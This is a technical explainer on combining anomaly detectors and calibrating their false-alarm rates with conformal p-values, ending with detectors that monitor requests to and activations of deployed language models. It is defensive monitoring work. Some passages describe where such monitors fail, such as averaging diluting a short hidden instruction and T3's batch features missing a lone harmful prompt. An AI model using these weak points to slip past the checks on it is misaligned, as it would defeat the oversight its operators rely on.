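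### Comparing at equal false-alarm rates

A fair test of a combination compares its detection rate with that of a single detector whose threshold is set to give the same false-alarm rate. Showing that the combination has fewer false alarms than its members is not enough, because raising a single detector's threshold also reduces false alarms.

How quickly a single detector loses detections depends on the shape of its scores. Assume that the scores of normal items and anomalies follow bell curves of equal width, with centres 2.49 standard deviations apart. This gives the 80% detection rate at 5% false alarms used so far. The last column shows what one detector would then achieve at each combination's false-alarm rate:

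| Rule | c | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | One detector at that false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0.0125% | 51% | 12% |
| Two of three | 0 | 0.725% | 90% | 52% |
| OR | 0 | 14.3% | 99% | 92% |
| AND | 0.5 | 2.5% | 66% | 70% |
| Two of three | 0.5 | 2.9% | 85% | 72% |
| OR | 0.5 | 9.6% | 90% | 88% |

When the detectors' errors are independent, every rule beats the single detector. Even the AND rule catches four times as many anomalies as one detector with an equally low false-alarm rate. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the AND rule does worse than one detector with a higher threshold, but the two-of-three rule still does clearly better.

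The engineer can also reset the detectors' thresholds so that each combination has the same false-alarm rate, say 5%. If the detectors' errors are independent, AND reaches that rate with detectors that each flag 37% of normal items, while OR needs detectors that each flag only 1.7%. Both combinations catch about 95% of anomalies. The two-of-three rule, with each detector set to flag 13.5% of normal items, catches 98%. Most of the difference between AND and OR in the first table therefore came from where the detectors' thresholds were set.

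In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) used this approach to evaluate majority votes. They moved the member detectors' thresholds together, keeping their false-alarm rates equal. This gave each vote a curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, which they could compare with the individual detectors' curves.

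### The best possible rule

There is a theoretical limit to what any combination of a given set of detectors can achieve. Let s be the list of scores an item receives. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, covers in detail, concerns the likelihood ratio

L(s) = p(s | anomaly) / p(s | normal)

According to the lemma, raising an alarm whenever L exceeds a suitable threshold detects at least as many anomalies as any other rule with the same limit on false alarms. Flagging a particular combination of scores adds a false alarm each time a normal item produces it and a detection each time an anomaly does. The best rule within the limit therefore flags the combinations with the most detections per false alarm first.

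Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar (2007), in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, applied the Neyman–Pearson lemma to detectors that output only an alarm or no alarm. Three such detectors can produce eight patterns of alarms, so there are 256 possible rules for which patterns to flag. Ranking the patterns by likelihood ratio reduces these to at most nine, and choosing randomly between neighbouring rules gives the false-alarm rates in between.

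For the three independent detectors in the example, the ratio is 4,096 when all three raise an alarm, 54 when two do, 0.71 when one does and 0.009 when none does. Each of the rules AND, two-of-three and OR is therefore the best for some limit on false alarms. A lone alarm has a ratio below 1, so it is slightly more likely for a normal item than for an anomaly. Barreno and colleagues prove that AND and OR are always among the optimal rules when detectors are independent and better than chance.

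When detectors are dependent, requiring both to raise an alarm may not be the best way to reduce false alarms. Barreno and colleagues construct an example in which detector A catches 70% of anomalies with a 20% false-alarm rate, and detector B catches 42.5% with a 40% rate. Requiring alarms from both catches 32.5% of anomalies with a 10% false-alarm rate. Requiring an alarm from A and none from B catches 37.5% with the same false-alarm rate. In this example, an alarm from B is evidence of an anomaly when considered alone, but evidence against one when A has also raised an alarm. A weighted vote with positive weights can't implement the better rule, because an alarm from B always adds to the total.

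Combining the detectors' full scores instead of their yes-or-no alarms can catch more anomalies at the same false alarm rate. If the three scores are independent and follow the bell curves above, ranking items by likelihood ratio is the same as ranking them by the sum of their scores. At a 5% false alarm rate, this catches 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 98% when requiring alarms from two of the three detectors. But the sum is ideal only because this type of anomaly raises all three scores equally. If another type of failure raised only the first detector's score, by 4.3 standard deviations, the ideal rule would ignore the other two detectors and again catch 99.6%. The sum would catch 80%, the same as a single detector in the original example.

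The two failures need different weights, but the normal data are identical in both cases, so normal data alone cannot determine the weights. An engineer can estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, p(s | normal), from a calibration set, but the numerator requires a model of the anomalies. Barreno and colleagues estimate both by counting how often each pattern of alarms occurs in labelled data, but some patterns never appear. Khreich, Granger and colleagues (2010) report in *Boolean Combination of Classifiers in the ROC Space* that a search over Boolean combinations performed significantly better than AND and OR. This search also needs labelled anomalies.

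Without labels, the engineer has to assume something about the numerator. If anomalies were spread evenly over all possible combinations of scores, the numerator would be constant, and the ideal rule would be to flag the combinations that are rarest among normal items. Fitting a second novelty detector to the scores therefore assumes an even spread, which is a poor assumption if real failures tend to produce high scores.

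### Where different errors come from

The most direct way to avoid shared false alarms is to give the detectors different information. In Tax's digit experiments, this helped more consistently than combining different algorithms. For a deployed model, one detector might use the length and timing of requests, another their wording, and a third the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). An unusually long but otherwise ordinary request might then trigger only the first detector.

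Two detectors meant to check different things may still use some of the same information. Yang and colleagues noticed this in preliminary experiments with a graph neural network, which represents each program or file partly by combining information from its neighbours. An unfamiliar attribute could affect the representations of neighbouring programs and files, making normal patterns of interaction look abnormal. They therefore trained their structural detector on a graph that kept only the types of entities and events, and used a separate detector for attributes such as file paths.

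Novello and colleagues note that researchers who monitor neural networks often apply one scoring method to several layers. But each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers, so an unusual input can easily produce high scores in many of them. Novello and colleagues instead compared 28 scoring methods and found that some captured complementary information while others were largely redundant, so adding methods doesn't necessarily add independent evidence.

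Another option is to train copies of one algorithm on different random samples of the data, or on different random subsets of the measurements. This makes the result depend less on the quirks of one training set. Jin and colleagues used random samples to create variety in their ensembles. But every sample comes from the same baseline, so a legitimate type of request that is missing from the baseline is missing from all the samples.

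Combining detectors trained on different periods can reduce false alarms. One trained on the past week will recognise a recently popular type of request, and one trained on the past year will recognise seasonal requests that the past week didn't contain. Alerting only when both detectors flag a request would suppress false alarms on either type. It would also suppress alarms about a failure that went unnoticed in either period, since one of the detectors would have learned to treat it as normal.

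Different algorithms can make different errors on the same data. In *On Heterogeneous Ensembles for Anomaly Detection*, Iglesias, Zseby and colleagues (2026) tested 14 algorithms on real and artificial tabular data. Small ensembles that mixed different types of algorithm outperformed individual algorithms, ensembles of a single type, and larger ensembles. They recommend combining three complementary methods by default. The best ensembles were smaller when performance was judged mainly on the highest-scoring items than when it was judged by AUROC. This matters for monitoring because operators can investigate only the highest-scoring items.

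### Getting below every member's false-alarm rate

David, Leshem and colleagues (2014), in *Expert-Based Fusion Algorithm of an Ensemble of Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, set out to fuse detectors so that the combination has a lower false-alarm rate than any of its members. Their method first groups outliers from past data into types and identifies the detectors that are best at recognising each type, which they call experts. If there are no labels, it uses the items that each detector ranks highest as stand-ins for outliers. For a new item, it finds the most similar type and computes

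fused score = s × (mean score of the experts) + (1 − s) × (mean score of the other detectors)

where s is the item's similarity to that type. When s is close to 1, a detector with no expertise in that type has little influence and can't easily cause a false alarm. When s is close to 0, however, the formula relies almost entirely on the detectors that are not experts. It is not obvious why they should be the better judges of an item unlike any known type.

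David and colleagues tested only a simpler rule, for a single type of outlier. They ran five algorithms based on distances to neighbours, each with 28 neighbourhood sizes, on the same 50,000 images that Kriegel and colleagues had used. Each of the 140 resulting detectors ranked the images from most to least anomalous. The AUROC was 0.801 when an image needed a high rank from all 140 detectors, compared with 0.744 when one high rank was enough. Perhaps the detectors agreed more often about real outliers than about the normal images they misjudged, which favours AND.

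David and colleagues attribute the improvement to fewer false positives. But the best ensemble built from a single algorithm had an AUROC of 0.797, so the gain over that ensemble was tiny. They also don't report false-alarm rates for the individual detectors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the combination raised fewer false alarms than its members. An AND rule, which raises an alarm only when every detector does, would always raise fewer unless all of one member's false alarms were shared by the others. Judging whether that reduction was worthwhile would still require comparing detection rates.

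ProvFusion, an intrusion detection system built by Yang and colleagues, provides stronger evidence. It uses three detectors, trained only on normal activity, to score an entity's attributes, structural role and interactions. It ranks each score against those from normal validation data, then uses the ranks in seven overlapping tests. Some tests use one detector's rank, and others combine two or three. Each test's threshold is its highest value on the normal validation data, and an entity must exceed at least four of the seven thresholds to raise an alarm.

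Across six datasets, ProvFusion found an average of 24.8 malicious entities with 6.2 false alarms. The next-best system, Velox, found 7.2 with 136.5 false alarms. Raising Velox's threshold to match ProvFusion's false alarms could only have reduced its detections, so ProvFusion would still lead at equal false-alarm rates. But ProvFusion also uses different component detectors from Velox, so its advantage can't be attributed to the combination rule alone. When Yang and colleagues simply fused the scores of Velox and MAGIC, the false alarms stayed as high as MAGIC's, and the fused system found fewer malicious entities than ProvFusion. On one dataset, MAGIC alone had raised about 16,500 false alarms while finding 22 malicious entities.

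## How can a combined detector be held to a stated false-alarm rate?

Engineers can estimate a combined detector's false-alarm rate by counting its alarms on a calibration set. To guarantee that at most one normal request in a thousand will raise an alarm, they need a threshold that keeps the rate within that limit whatever the distribution of the scores. Conformal p-values provide such a threshold for a single detector. Extending the method to several detectors is harder because their scores for the same request are usually dependent.

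### A p-value from normal data alone

Suppose the calibration set contains n normal items and the detector gives a new item the score s. The conformal p-value of the new item is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

If 19 of 999 calibration items score at least as high as the new item, the new item's p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.02. The 1 is added to both numbers because the ranking includes the new item itself.

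The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the new item is normal, every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. This holds when the new item and the calibration items are independent draws from the same distribution and the engineer trained the detector on other data. It fails when user traffic changes after calibration. Under exchangeability, a normal item is equally likely to have any rank, so it lands in the top 20 of 1,000 with probability 2%. Raising an alarm whenever p ≤ α therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most α for any detector, however many anomalies it misses. When anomalies are rare, most items with a p-value of 0.02 are normal, so that p-value doesn't mean the item has a 2% chance of being normal.

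With n calibration items, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which an item gets if it scores higher than all of them. With 999 calibration items, no p-value can be below 0.001, so a threshold of 0.0001 would never trigger an alarm. That threshold needs at least 9,999 items.

### The rate for the calibration set in hand

The guarantee above is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that an average offers little assurance to a company that has paid for one dataset and will use it for every future decision.

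With 999 calibration items and a threshold of 0.01, a new item raises an alarm if it scores higher than the tenth-highest calibration item. If that calibration item's score happens to be low, the cutoff is too low for every later request and causes too many false alarms. When scores are continuous, the actual false-alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution across calibration sets, where n is the number of calibration items, α is the threshold, and ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. In this example, the distribution is Beta(10, 990), which has a mean of 1%, but about 7% of calibration sets give a rate above 1.5%.

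The relative spread of the false-alarm rate is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration items and α is the threshold, so low rates are harder to set precisely. Bates and colleagues note that with 1,600 calibration items, a threshold of 10% is very unlikely to produce a rate above 12%, but a threshold of 1% may still produce one above 1.5%.

A stricter threshold can correct this. In the example, raising an alarm only when p ≤ 0.006 keeps the actual false-alarm rate below 1% for at least nine calibration sets in ten. Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values themselves so that, with a chosen confidence, they are valid at every threshold at once. For 1,000 calibration items and 90% confidence, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. Either method makes the detector miss more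 anomalies.

### Four ways to combine p-values

Suppose three detectors give one request the p-values 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30. The engineer wants a single p-value for the hypothesis that the request is normal.

Fisher's method adds the logarithms:

F = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃)

If the p-values are independent and uniform on normal items, F follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom for each p-value. Here F is 16.7, which about 1.1% of normal items would exceed. Fisher's method ranks items by the product of their p-values, so it resembles the product rule that did well in Tax's experiments.

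Bonferroni's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of detectors, K, and raises an alarm if the result is at most α, the stated false-alarm rate. This is the same as raising an alarm when any detector's p-value is at most α/K. Each detector then raises a false alarm with probability at most α/K, so the probability that at least one does can't exceed the sum of these K probabilities, which is at most α, however the detectors depend on one another.

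Simes's method uses all K p-values, not just the smallest. It multiplies the i-th smallest by K/i and takes the lowest result as the combined p-value. An equivalent procedure, the Benjamini-Hochberg step, compares the smallest p-value with α/K, the next with 2α/K, and so on, and raises an alarm if any p-value is at or below its threshold. Several moderately low p-values can therefore raise an alarm even if none is low enough to raise one under Bonferroni's method.

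Simes's method gives exactly the stated false-alarm rate when the detectors are independent, but some kinds of dependence raise the rate. For example, suppose two detectors never both give a normal item a p-value below 0.025, but whenever one gives a p-value between 0.025 and 0.05, so does the other. At a stated rate of 5%, the method flags the 2.5% of normal items that only the first detector puts below 0.025, the 2.5% that only the second does, and the 2.5% that both put between 0.025 and 0.05, so the actual rate is 7.5%. Multiplying the combined p-value by the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, where K is the number of detectors, keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the stated rate under any kind of dependence. For two detectors the sum is 1.5, which is the ratio of the actual rate to the stated rate in this example.

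| Method | Calculation | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | F = 16.7, six degrees of freedom | 0.011 |
| Bonferroni | 3 × 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Simes | lowest of 3 × 0.02, 3/2 × 0.04 and 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Simes with harmonic correction | 0.06 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) | 0.11 |

Only Fisher's method flags the request at a threshold of 5%. But its result is invalid if the detectors are near copies of one another, because it then counts the same evidence three times. With three exact copies, the actual false-alarm rates are:

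| Stated rate | Actual rate of Fisher's method |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12.3% |
| 1% | 6.1% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% |

The error grows as the stated rate falls, so it is worst at the low rates a busy service needs. When the detectors are copies of one another, Bonferroni's method gives fewer false alarms than stated. A stated 5% becomes an actual 1.7%, and some detections are lost unnecessarily.

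### Correcting for measured correlation

One way to correct Fisher's method is to measure how strongly the detectors' p-values are correlated on normal data and adjust for it. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues do this in *Combine and Conquer* (2024) for detectors of unfamiliar images. They convert each score into a p-value using held-out normal images, compute F, and apply Morton Brown's 1975 correction.

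Brown's correction treats F as c times a chi-squared variable with k′ degrees of freedom, where

c = Var(F) / (2 × mean(F)) and k′ = 2 × mean(F)² / Var(F)

For three detectors, the mean of F on normal items is 6. If the detectors are independent, the variance is 12, so c = 1 and k′ = 6, which is the ordinary Fisher method. If they are copies of one another, the variance is 36, so c = 3 and k′ = 2, which gives the correct distribution for a single p-value counted three times.

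Dadalto and colleagues also use Stouffer's method, which turns each p-value into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve and adds the points. Hartung's correction divides the sum by a larger number when the points are correlated. It estimates the correlation from how much the points for one normal item differ between detectors, since detectors that agree produce nearly equal points. For the request with p-values 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30, the corrected results depend on the correlation between the transformed p-values:

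| Correlation | Fisher with Brown's correction | Stouffer with Hartung's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.062 | 0.075 |

Both corrections are approximate. Brown's matches only the mean and variance of F, but the false-alarm rate depends on the upper tail. Dadalto and colleagues also compute p-values without adding one to the numerator and denominator, as the conformal formula does, so an item more extreme than all the held-out images gets a p-value of zero and an infinite F. They acknowledge that errors in the estimated distributions can affect their method.

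The correction doesn't change how items rank, so it doesn't affect the AUROC. Dadalto and colleagues combined 14 detectors on an image classifier and tested them on eight collections of unfamiliar images. The average AUROC was 0.898 for Fisher's method, 0.896 for Stouffer's, 0.892 for Simes's, 0.885 for the smallest p-value alone, and 0.884 for the best single detector. Averaging standardised scores gave 0.893, so converting to p-values improved the ranking only slightly. Consistency was a stronger reason to combine detectors. Several individual detectors came first on one collection and did badly on another, while Fisher's method was always among the top four.

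### A guarantee under any dependence

Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, wanted a proven limit on false alarms without having to model the dependence between detectors. They also wanted it to hold for the calibration set in hand. Their algorithm uses the Benjamini-Hochberg step with the harmonic correction and an additional safety margin ε:

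1. Compute all K scores for every item in the calibration set.
2. Compute the K scores of the new item and convert each into a conformal p-value.
3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
4. Compare the i-th smallest with iα / (C × K), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).
5. Raise an alarm if at least one p-value is at or below its limit.

With ε = 1, the p-values 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30 would raise an alarm only if the engineer accepted a false-alarm rate of at least 22%, half of which comes from the safety margin.

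The proof shows why the harmonic sum is enough. Leave out ε for a moment, treat the p-values as exact, and write H for the harmonic sum. The K limits divide the low p-values into K bands, each α/(HK) wide. On a normal item, any one detector's p-value lands in a given band with probability α/(HK). A p-value in the j-th band can contribute to an alarm only if at least j p-values do. If these detectors divide the responsibility for the alarm equally, each one's share is at most 1/j. Adding up the bands, a detector's expected share is at most

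(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) × α/(HK) = α/K

and K detectors together account for at most α. The argument never uses the relationship between the detectors.

The actual probability that a p-value falls below one of the limits may, by chance, be higher than it should be for a particular calibration set. Dividing the limits by 1 + ε allows for an excess of up to a proportion ε. According to the theorem, if the calibration set is large enough to keep the excess within this margin for every detector and limit, the false-alarm rate for that set is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. By the paper's formula, five detectors with ε = 1 and δ = 10% need about 2,500 calibration items for a limit of 10%, and about a hundred times as many for a limit of 0.1%.

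Magesh and colleagues explain that they couldn't simply rely on the uncorrected step, which is safe under a particular form of positive dependence. Conformal p-values of different items have this dependence, but the p-values that several detectors give the same item may not, because they all depend on that item.

They tested the algorithm on two image classifiers, ResNet34 and DenseNet. With CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, as the normal baseline, they tried four collections of other images as anomalies. They combined three types of score: Mahalanobis distances in several layers, unusual correlations between features in several layers (the Gram scores), and an "energy" score computed from the classifier's outputs. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rate across the four collections at a false-alarm rate of 10%:

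| Classifier | Mahalanobis, one layer | Gram, summed over layers | Energy | All scores combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 83–91% | 92–96% | 73–81% | 97–98% |
| DenseNet | 83–93% | 80–90% | 42–97% | 95–98% |

As in the previous experiments, the main benefit was that the combination detected anomalies in every collection. Different scores caught different anomalies. The fourth layer of ResNet34 was useful for photographs of house numbers, and other layers for indoor scenes. This may be why a simple vote, which required alarms from at least half of the scores, caught only 81–91% on ResNet34. The Bonferroni version never did better than the Benjamini-Hochberg version, but trailed by at most 3.5 percentage points. Results were less even with CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds of object. On DenseNet, the Gram scores alone caught 78% of the house numbers, but combining them with the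 Mahalanobis scores caught 71%.

The measured false-alarm rates stayed below the theoretical limit in all four pairings of classifier and normal dataset. However, the 5,000 calibration images came from the training dataset. Magesh and colleagues didn't use them to fit the Mahalanobis and Gram scores, but the pre-trained classifiers had presumably been trained on them. A classifier may respond differently to images it was trained on, which would violate exchangeability. A 10% false-alarm rate is also far too high for a busy service. With eleven scores, ε = 1 and a limit of 0.1%, a single detector could raise an alarm on its own only if its p-value were below about 0.000015. A p-value that small requires at least 66,000 calibration items.

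E-values offer another kind of protection against dependence. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average over normal items is at most 1, so at most a share α of normal items can have an e-value of 1/α or more. The average of several e-values is itself an e-value, no matter how they depend on one another. One way to make an e-value from a p-value is

e = 1 / (2√p)

The three p-values 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30 become 3.5, 2.5 and 0.9, which average 2.3. An alarm at a 5% false-alarm rate requires an average of at least 20. Even three p-values of 0.001 would give an average of only 15.8, so for a single decision this conversion is much more conservative than the harmonic correction. Other conversions give more weight to very small p-values and less to moderate ones.

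### Calibrating the combined score

Most of these precautions are unnecessary if the engineer treats the whole combination as one detector. It outputs a single number for each item, and the engineer can compute a conformal p-value for that number using normal data kept out of every earlier step. The false-alarm guarantee then holds for any fusion rule and any dependence between the detectors, because the calibration items pass through the same combination as the new item. Multiplying every combined p-value by the harmonic sum no longer has any effect, because it doesn't change their ranking.

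Reehorst and Schniter (2025) use this approach in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*. They choose the final threshold from the Beta distribution described above, so that the false-alarm rate for the calibration set in hand stays below α with probability 1 − δ. This requires a further set of normal data, and the engineer must fix the combination before looking at that set.

With the false-alarm rate taken care of, the remaining question is which rule catches the most anomalies. Reehorst and Schniter propose a rule based on the likelihood ratio. They convert each p-value into a point u on the standard bell curve, so that u is large when the item looks unusual. They then assume that an anomaly raises the average u of every detector by at least a small amount ε (a different quantity from the safety margin above), without knowing by how much. For each item, the method uses the increases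 that best explain its scores. The combined score is the sum over detectors of

u²/2 if u > ε, and εu − ε²/2 otherwise

A very low p-value from one detector therefore raises the combined score a lot, while a very high one lowers it only a little. Suppose two detectors give an item p-values of 0.02 and 0.98. The corresponding values of u are 2.05 and −2.05, which sum to zero under Stouffer's method, so the item appears entirely ordinary. With ε = 0.25, the likelihood-ratio method gives 2.11 − 0.54 = 1.57, which keeps most of the first detector's contribution.

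Reehorst and Schniter compared the rules on 24 scores for images, derived mainly from networks that had learned to recognise altered copies of the same picture. In the first two columns below, the anomalies came from other image collections and the false-alarm rate was 5%. In the third, the normal baseline was nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and the anomalies were the remaining class. That is a harder task, and they used a false-alarm rate of 25%. The figures are average detection rates:

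| Rule | CIFAR-10 normal | House numbers normal | One class left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 86.2% | 97.8% | 75.2% |
| Fisher | 86.2% | 97.8% | 73.3% |
| Stouffer | 86.3% | 97.6% | 73.7% |
| Simes | 80.1% | 95.2% | 74.3% |
| Bonferroni | 79.2% | 94.9% | 73.3% |

The new method nearly tied with Fisher's and Stouffer's at 5%. All three clearly beat Simes's and Bonferroni's, which depend more on the few most extreme scores. On the harder task, the new method led by about one point. The thresholds came from the test images so that every rule had the same false-alarm rate. This makes the comparison fair but doesn't test the guarantee. Reehorst and Schniter also examined how ε affected performance on one set of labelled anomalies and then used ε = 0.25 everywhere, so labels may have had a small influence on the method.

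Their method models the detectors as independent, though they don't expect them to be. When they used the correlations measured on normal images instead, the average AUROC fell from 0.968 to 0.931 with CIFAR-10 as the baseline and from 0.993 to 0.979 with house numbers. A model of normal correlations assigns higher anomaly scores when detectors disagree, whereas the anomalies here may have tended to raise many scores together. The result suggests that wrongly assuming independence can do little harm to the ranking of items, provided the final threshold comes from calibration.

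Adding detectors did not always help. On the harder task, four scores from the best network caught 80.3% of anomalies, and adding the other 20 scores reduced this to 75.2%. Calibration did not exclude weak detectors from either version, because weak detectors also have valid p-values.

### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

All the methods so far limit the probability that a normal item raises an alarm. An operator may care more about the share of alarms that are false, because that determines how much of the reviewers' time is wasted. The false discovery rate is the expected value of this share, counting it as zero when there are no alarms. For the service with a million requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% meant that more than 99.9% of alarms were false.

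The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can limit the false discovery rate to a chosen level α when the engineer applies it across requests instead of across detectors. The engineer computes one p-value for each of the m requests in a batch, for example from the calibrated combined score. The engineer then finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most iα/m, and flags the i requests with the smallest p-values.

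The p-values of different requests are dependent even when the requests are independent, because the engineer computes them all from the same calibration set. If the scores in that set happen to be low, every new request gets too small a p-value. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between two such p-values is only 1/(n + 2) for n calibration items, or about 0.001 when n is 999. They also prove that the dependence is of a positive kind under which the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate below α, on average over calibration sets.

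Fisher's method is more sensitive to tiny correlations between p-values. An engineer might use it to test whether a batch of requests contains any anomaly, by combining the p-values of all the requests, and the correlations then add up. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, a test with a stated false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5% on average. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the actual rate exceeds 70%.

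Controlling the false discovery rate still requires a large calibration set when the events are rare. To flag 10 of a million requests at a false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure needs 10 p-values of at most one in a million, which requires at least 999,999 calibration items. With 99,999 items, the smallest possible p-value is 0.00001, and at least 100 requests would have to reach it before the procedure flagged any. About 10 normal requests would reach it by chance, so even if all 10 real cases did too, the total would be about 20 and the procedure would flag nothing.

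The false discovery rate is also an average over batches. On a day with no anomalies, every alarm is false, so a 10% limit means the probability of any alarm that day is at most 10%. If there is an alarm, all the reviewers' work that day is wasted.

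## What can the detectors watch in a deployed model?

The methods described so far work on detectors' scores, whatever the detectors measure. In a factory, the measurements might be temperature and pressure. A request to a language model is text, so an engineer must turn it into numbers before a novelty detector can score it. An input detector scores the text of the request, without access to the model that will answer it. An activation detector scores the activations that the model computes while it reads the request and writes a reply.

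A company that uses another firm's model over the internet usually can't read the model's activations, so an input detector may be the only option. Such a detector can stop a request before the model begins to answer, and it still works if the company switches to another model. However, it doesn't measure how the model responds, so it gives a dangerous request the same score whether the model refuses it or answers it in full. An activation detector may be able to tell these two cases apart, but it needs access to the model's internals and a separate normal baseline for every model.

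### Turning a text into one vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token. LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so a request of 50 tokens produces more than six million numbers. Longer requests produce more, but the detectors described so far need the same number of measurements for every item. The engineer therefore chooses a layer and reduces its token vectors to one, usually by averaging them or keeping only the last.

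Averaging gives every token the same weight, so a five-token instruction hidden in a 500-token document contributes only 1% of the average. Using the last token's vector instead avoids this dilution. In most language models, a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole text. But that vector is mainly used to predict the next word, and it may retain little information about something much earlier in the text.

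The choice of layer matters because early layers mainly represent the input words, while the final ones mainly represent the prediction of the next word. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, use a layer in between, such as the 25th in LLaMA3-8B, where they expect features relevant to safety to have formed. They read this layer at the last token of the reply, so their detector can raise an alarm only after the model has finished answering.

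Even for a single vector of 4,096 numbers, computing a Mahalanobis distance requires estimating a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries.

Input detectors usually take their vector from an embedding model, a separate and often smaller network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The engineer typically scales each vector to length 1. The squared distance between two vectors is then 2(1 − c), where c is the cosine of the angle between them. This distance is 0.1 when c is 0.95, and 2 when the vectors are at right angles.

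### Scoring the request

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) introduces T3, an input detector that learns only from safe prompts. Its normal baseline is about 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions for AI assistants.

The title refers to a peculiarity of long vectors. If an item consists of 1,024 independent measurements, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable point is the centre, where every measurement is average. Yet almost every item lies between 30 and 34 units from the centre, because 1,024 small deviations add up. An item only 5 units away would have a very high probability density but look nothing like a normal item. Ganguly and colleagues found that the embeddings of 10,000 safe prompts also form a hollow shell. A detector that measures only distance from the centre will miss any anomaly inside the shell.

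T3 describes each prompt by its neighbours instead:

1. Three embedding models each turn the prompt into a vector of length 1.
2. Around every safe reference prompt, T3 draws a ball just large enough to hold its k nearest neighbours among the other reference prompts. The new prompt's "precision" is 1 if it falls inside at least one ball and 0 otherwise. Its "density" is the number of balls it falls inside, divided by k times the number of reference prompts.
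3. T3 then draws a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to hold its k nearest neighbours among the other new prompts in the same batch. "Recall" is the share of reference prompts inside this ball, and "coverage" is 1 if there is at least one.
4. Four features from each of three embedding models make 12 numbers. T3 fits a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine, a boundary method, to the 12 numbers of safe prompts. The fitted model gives the novelty score.

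T3 therefore already combines detectors, using a fusion rule learned from normal data. Because the last step learns which feature values are normal, it can flag a prompt that lies inside unusually many balls as well as one that lies inside none.

The third step makes a prompt's score depend on the other prompts in the batch. Ganguly and colleagues prove that a safe prompt in a batch of n has an expected recall of k/n. This is because, if a reference prompt and the other n − 1 prompts in the batch all come from the same distribution, the reference prompt is equally likely to have any of the n ranks by distance from the prompt T3 is scoring. It is therefore among the k nearest with probability k/n.

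This argument doesn't use the position of the prompt that T3 is scoring, so a single harmful prompt in a batch of safe ones also has an expected recall of k/n. The same reasoning applies to coverage. Neither feature can reveal the harmful prompt, however strange it is. They help only when the batch contains several similar harmful prompts, because each one's ball then fills with the others before it reaches any safe reference prompt.

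Each benchmark supplied the test batches with many prompts from one harmful dataset. When Ganguly and colleagues removed recall and coverage, the error on four benchmarks rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. A service that receives 10 harmful requests in a million would probably have an error closer to the higher range.

This kind of detector can also check the model's replies. Ganguly and colleagues had T3 check each reply every 20 tokens, so the system could stop a harmful one midway. The checks slowed generation by 1.5% for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000, though the model writing the replies was very small.

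### What the 40-fold improvement measures

Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on 18 benchmarks covering toxic language, hate speech, jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), harmful prompts in many languages, and harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. They report up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models trained on labelled examples of harm. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, the false positive rate was 2.0% for T3 and 75.2% for a safety model called DuoGuard.

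The paper defines this figure as the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones, but the reported values don't fit that definition. In one test, with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, the figure was 4.35%, which matches 2 of the harmful prompts but would be 10.9 of the safe ones. In another, with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, it was 22.17%, which matches 133 of the harmful prompts but would be 332.5 of the safe ones. The values therefore appear to be the share of harmful prompts missed when the threshold accepts 95% of safe ones.

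On this reading, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, T3 missed 2% of the offensive posts and DuoGuard missed 75%. That false-alarm rate would still be far too high for a busy service.

The size of the improvement also depends on the competitor and the benchmark. The table shows the version of T3 with the support vector machine, alongside the lowest miss rate that any other method achieved on the same prompts:

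| Source of harmful texts | AUROC of T3 | Missed by T3 | Missed by the best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 2% | 52% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.991 | 4% | 11% |
| Civil Comments | 0.968 | 17% | 14% |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17% | 67% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 59% | 36% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 68% | 71% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 88% | 73% |

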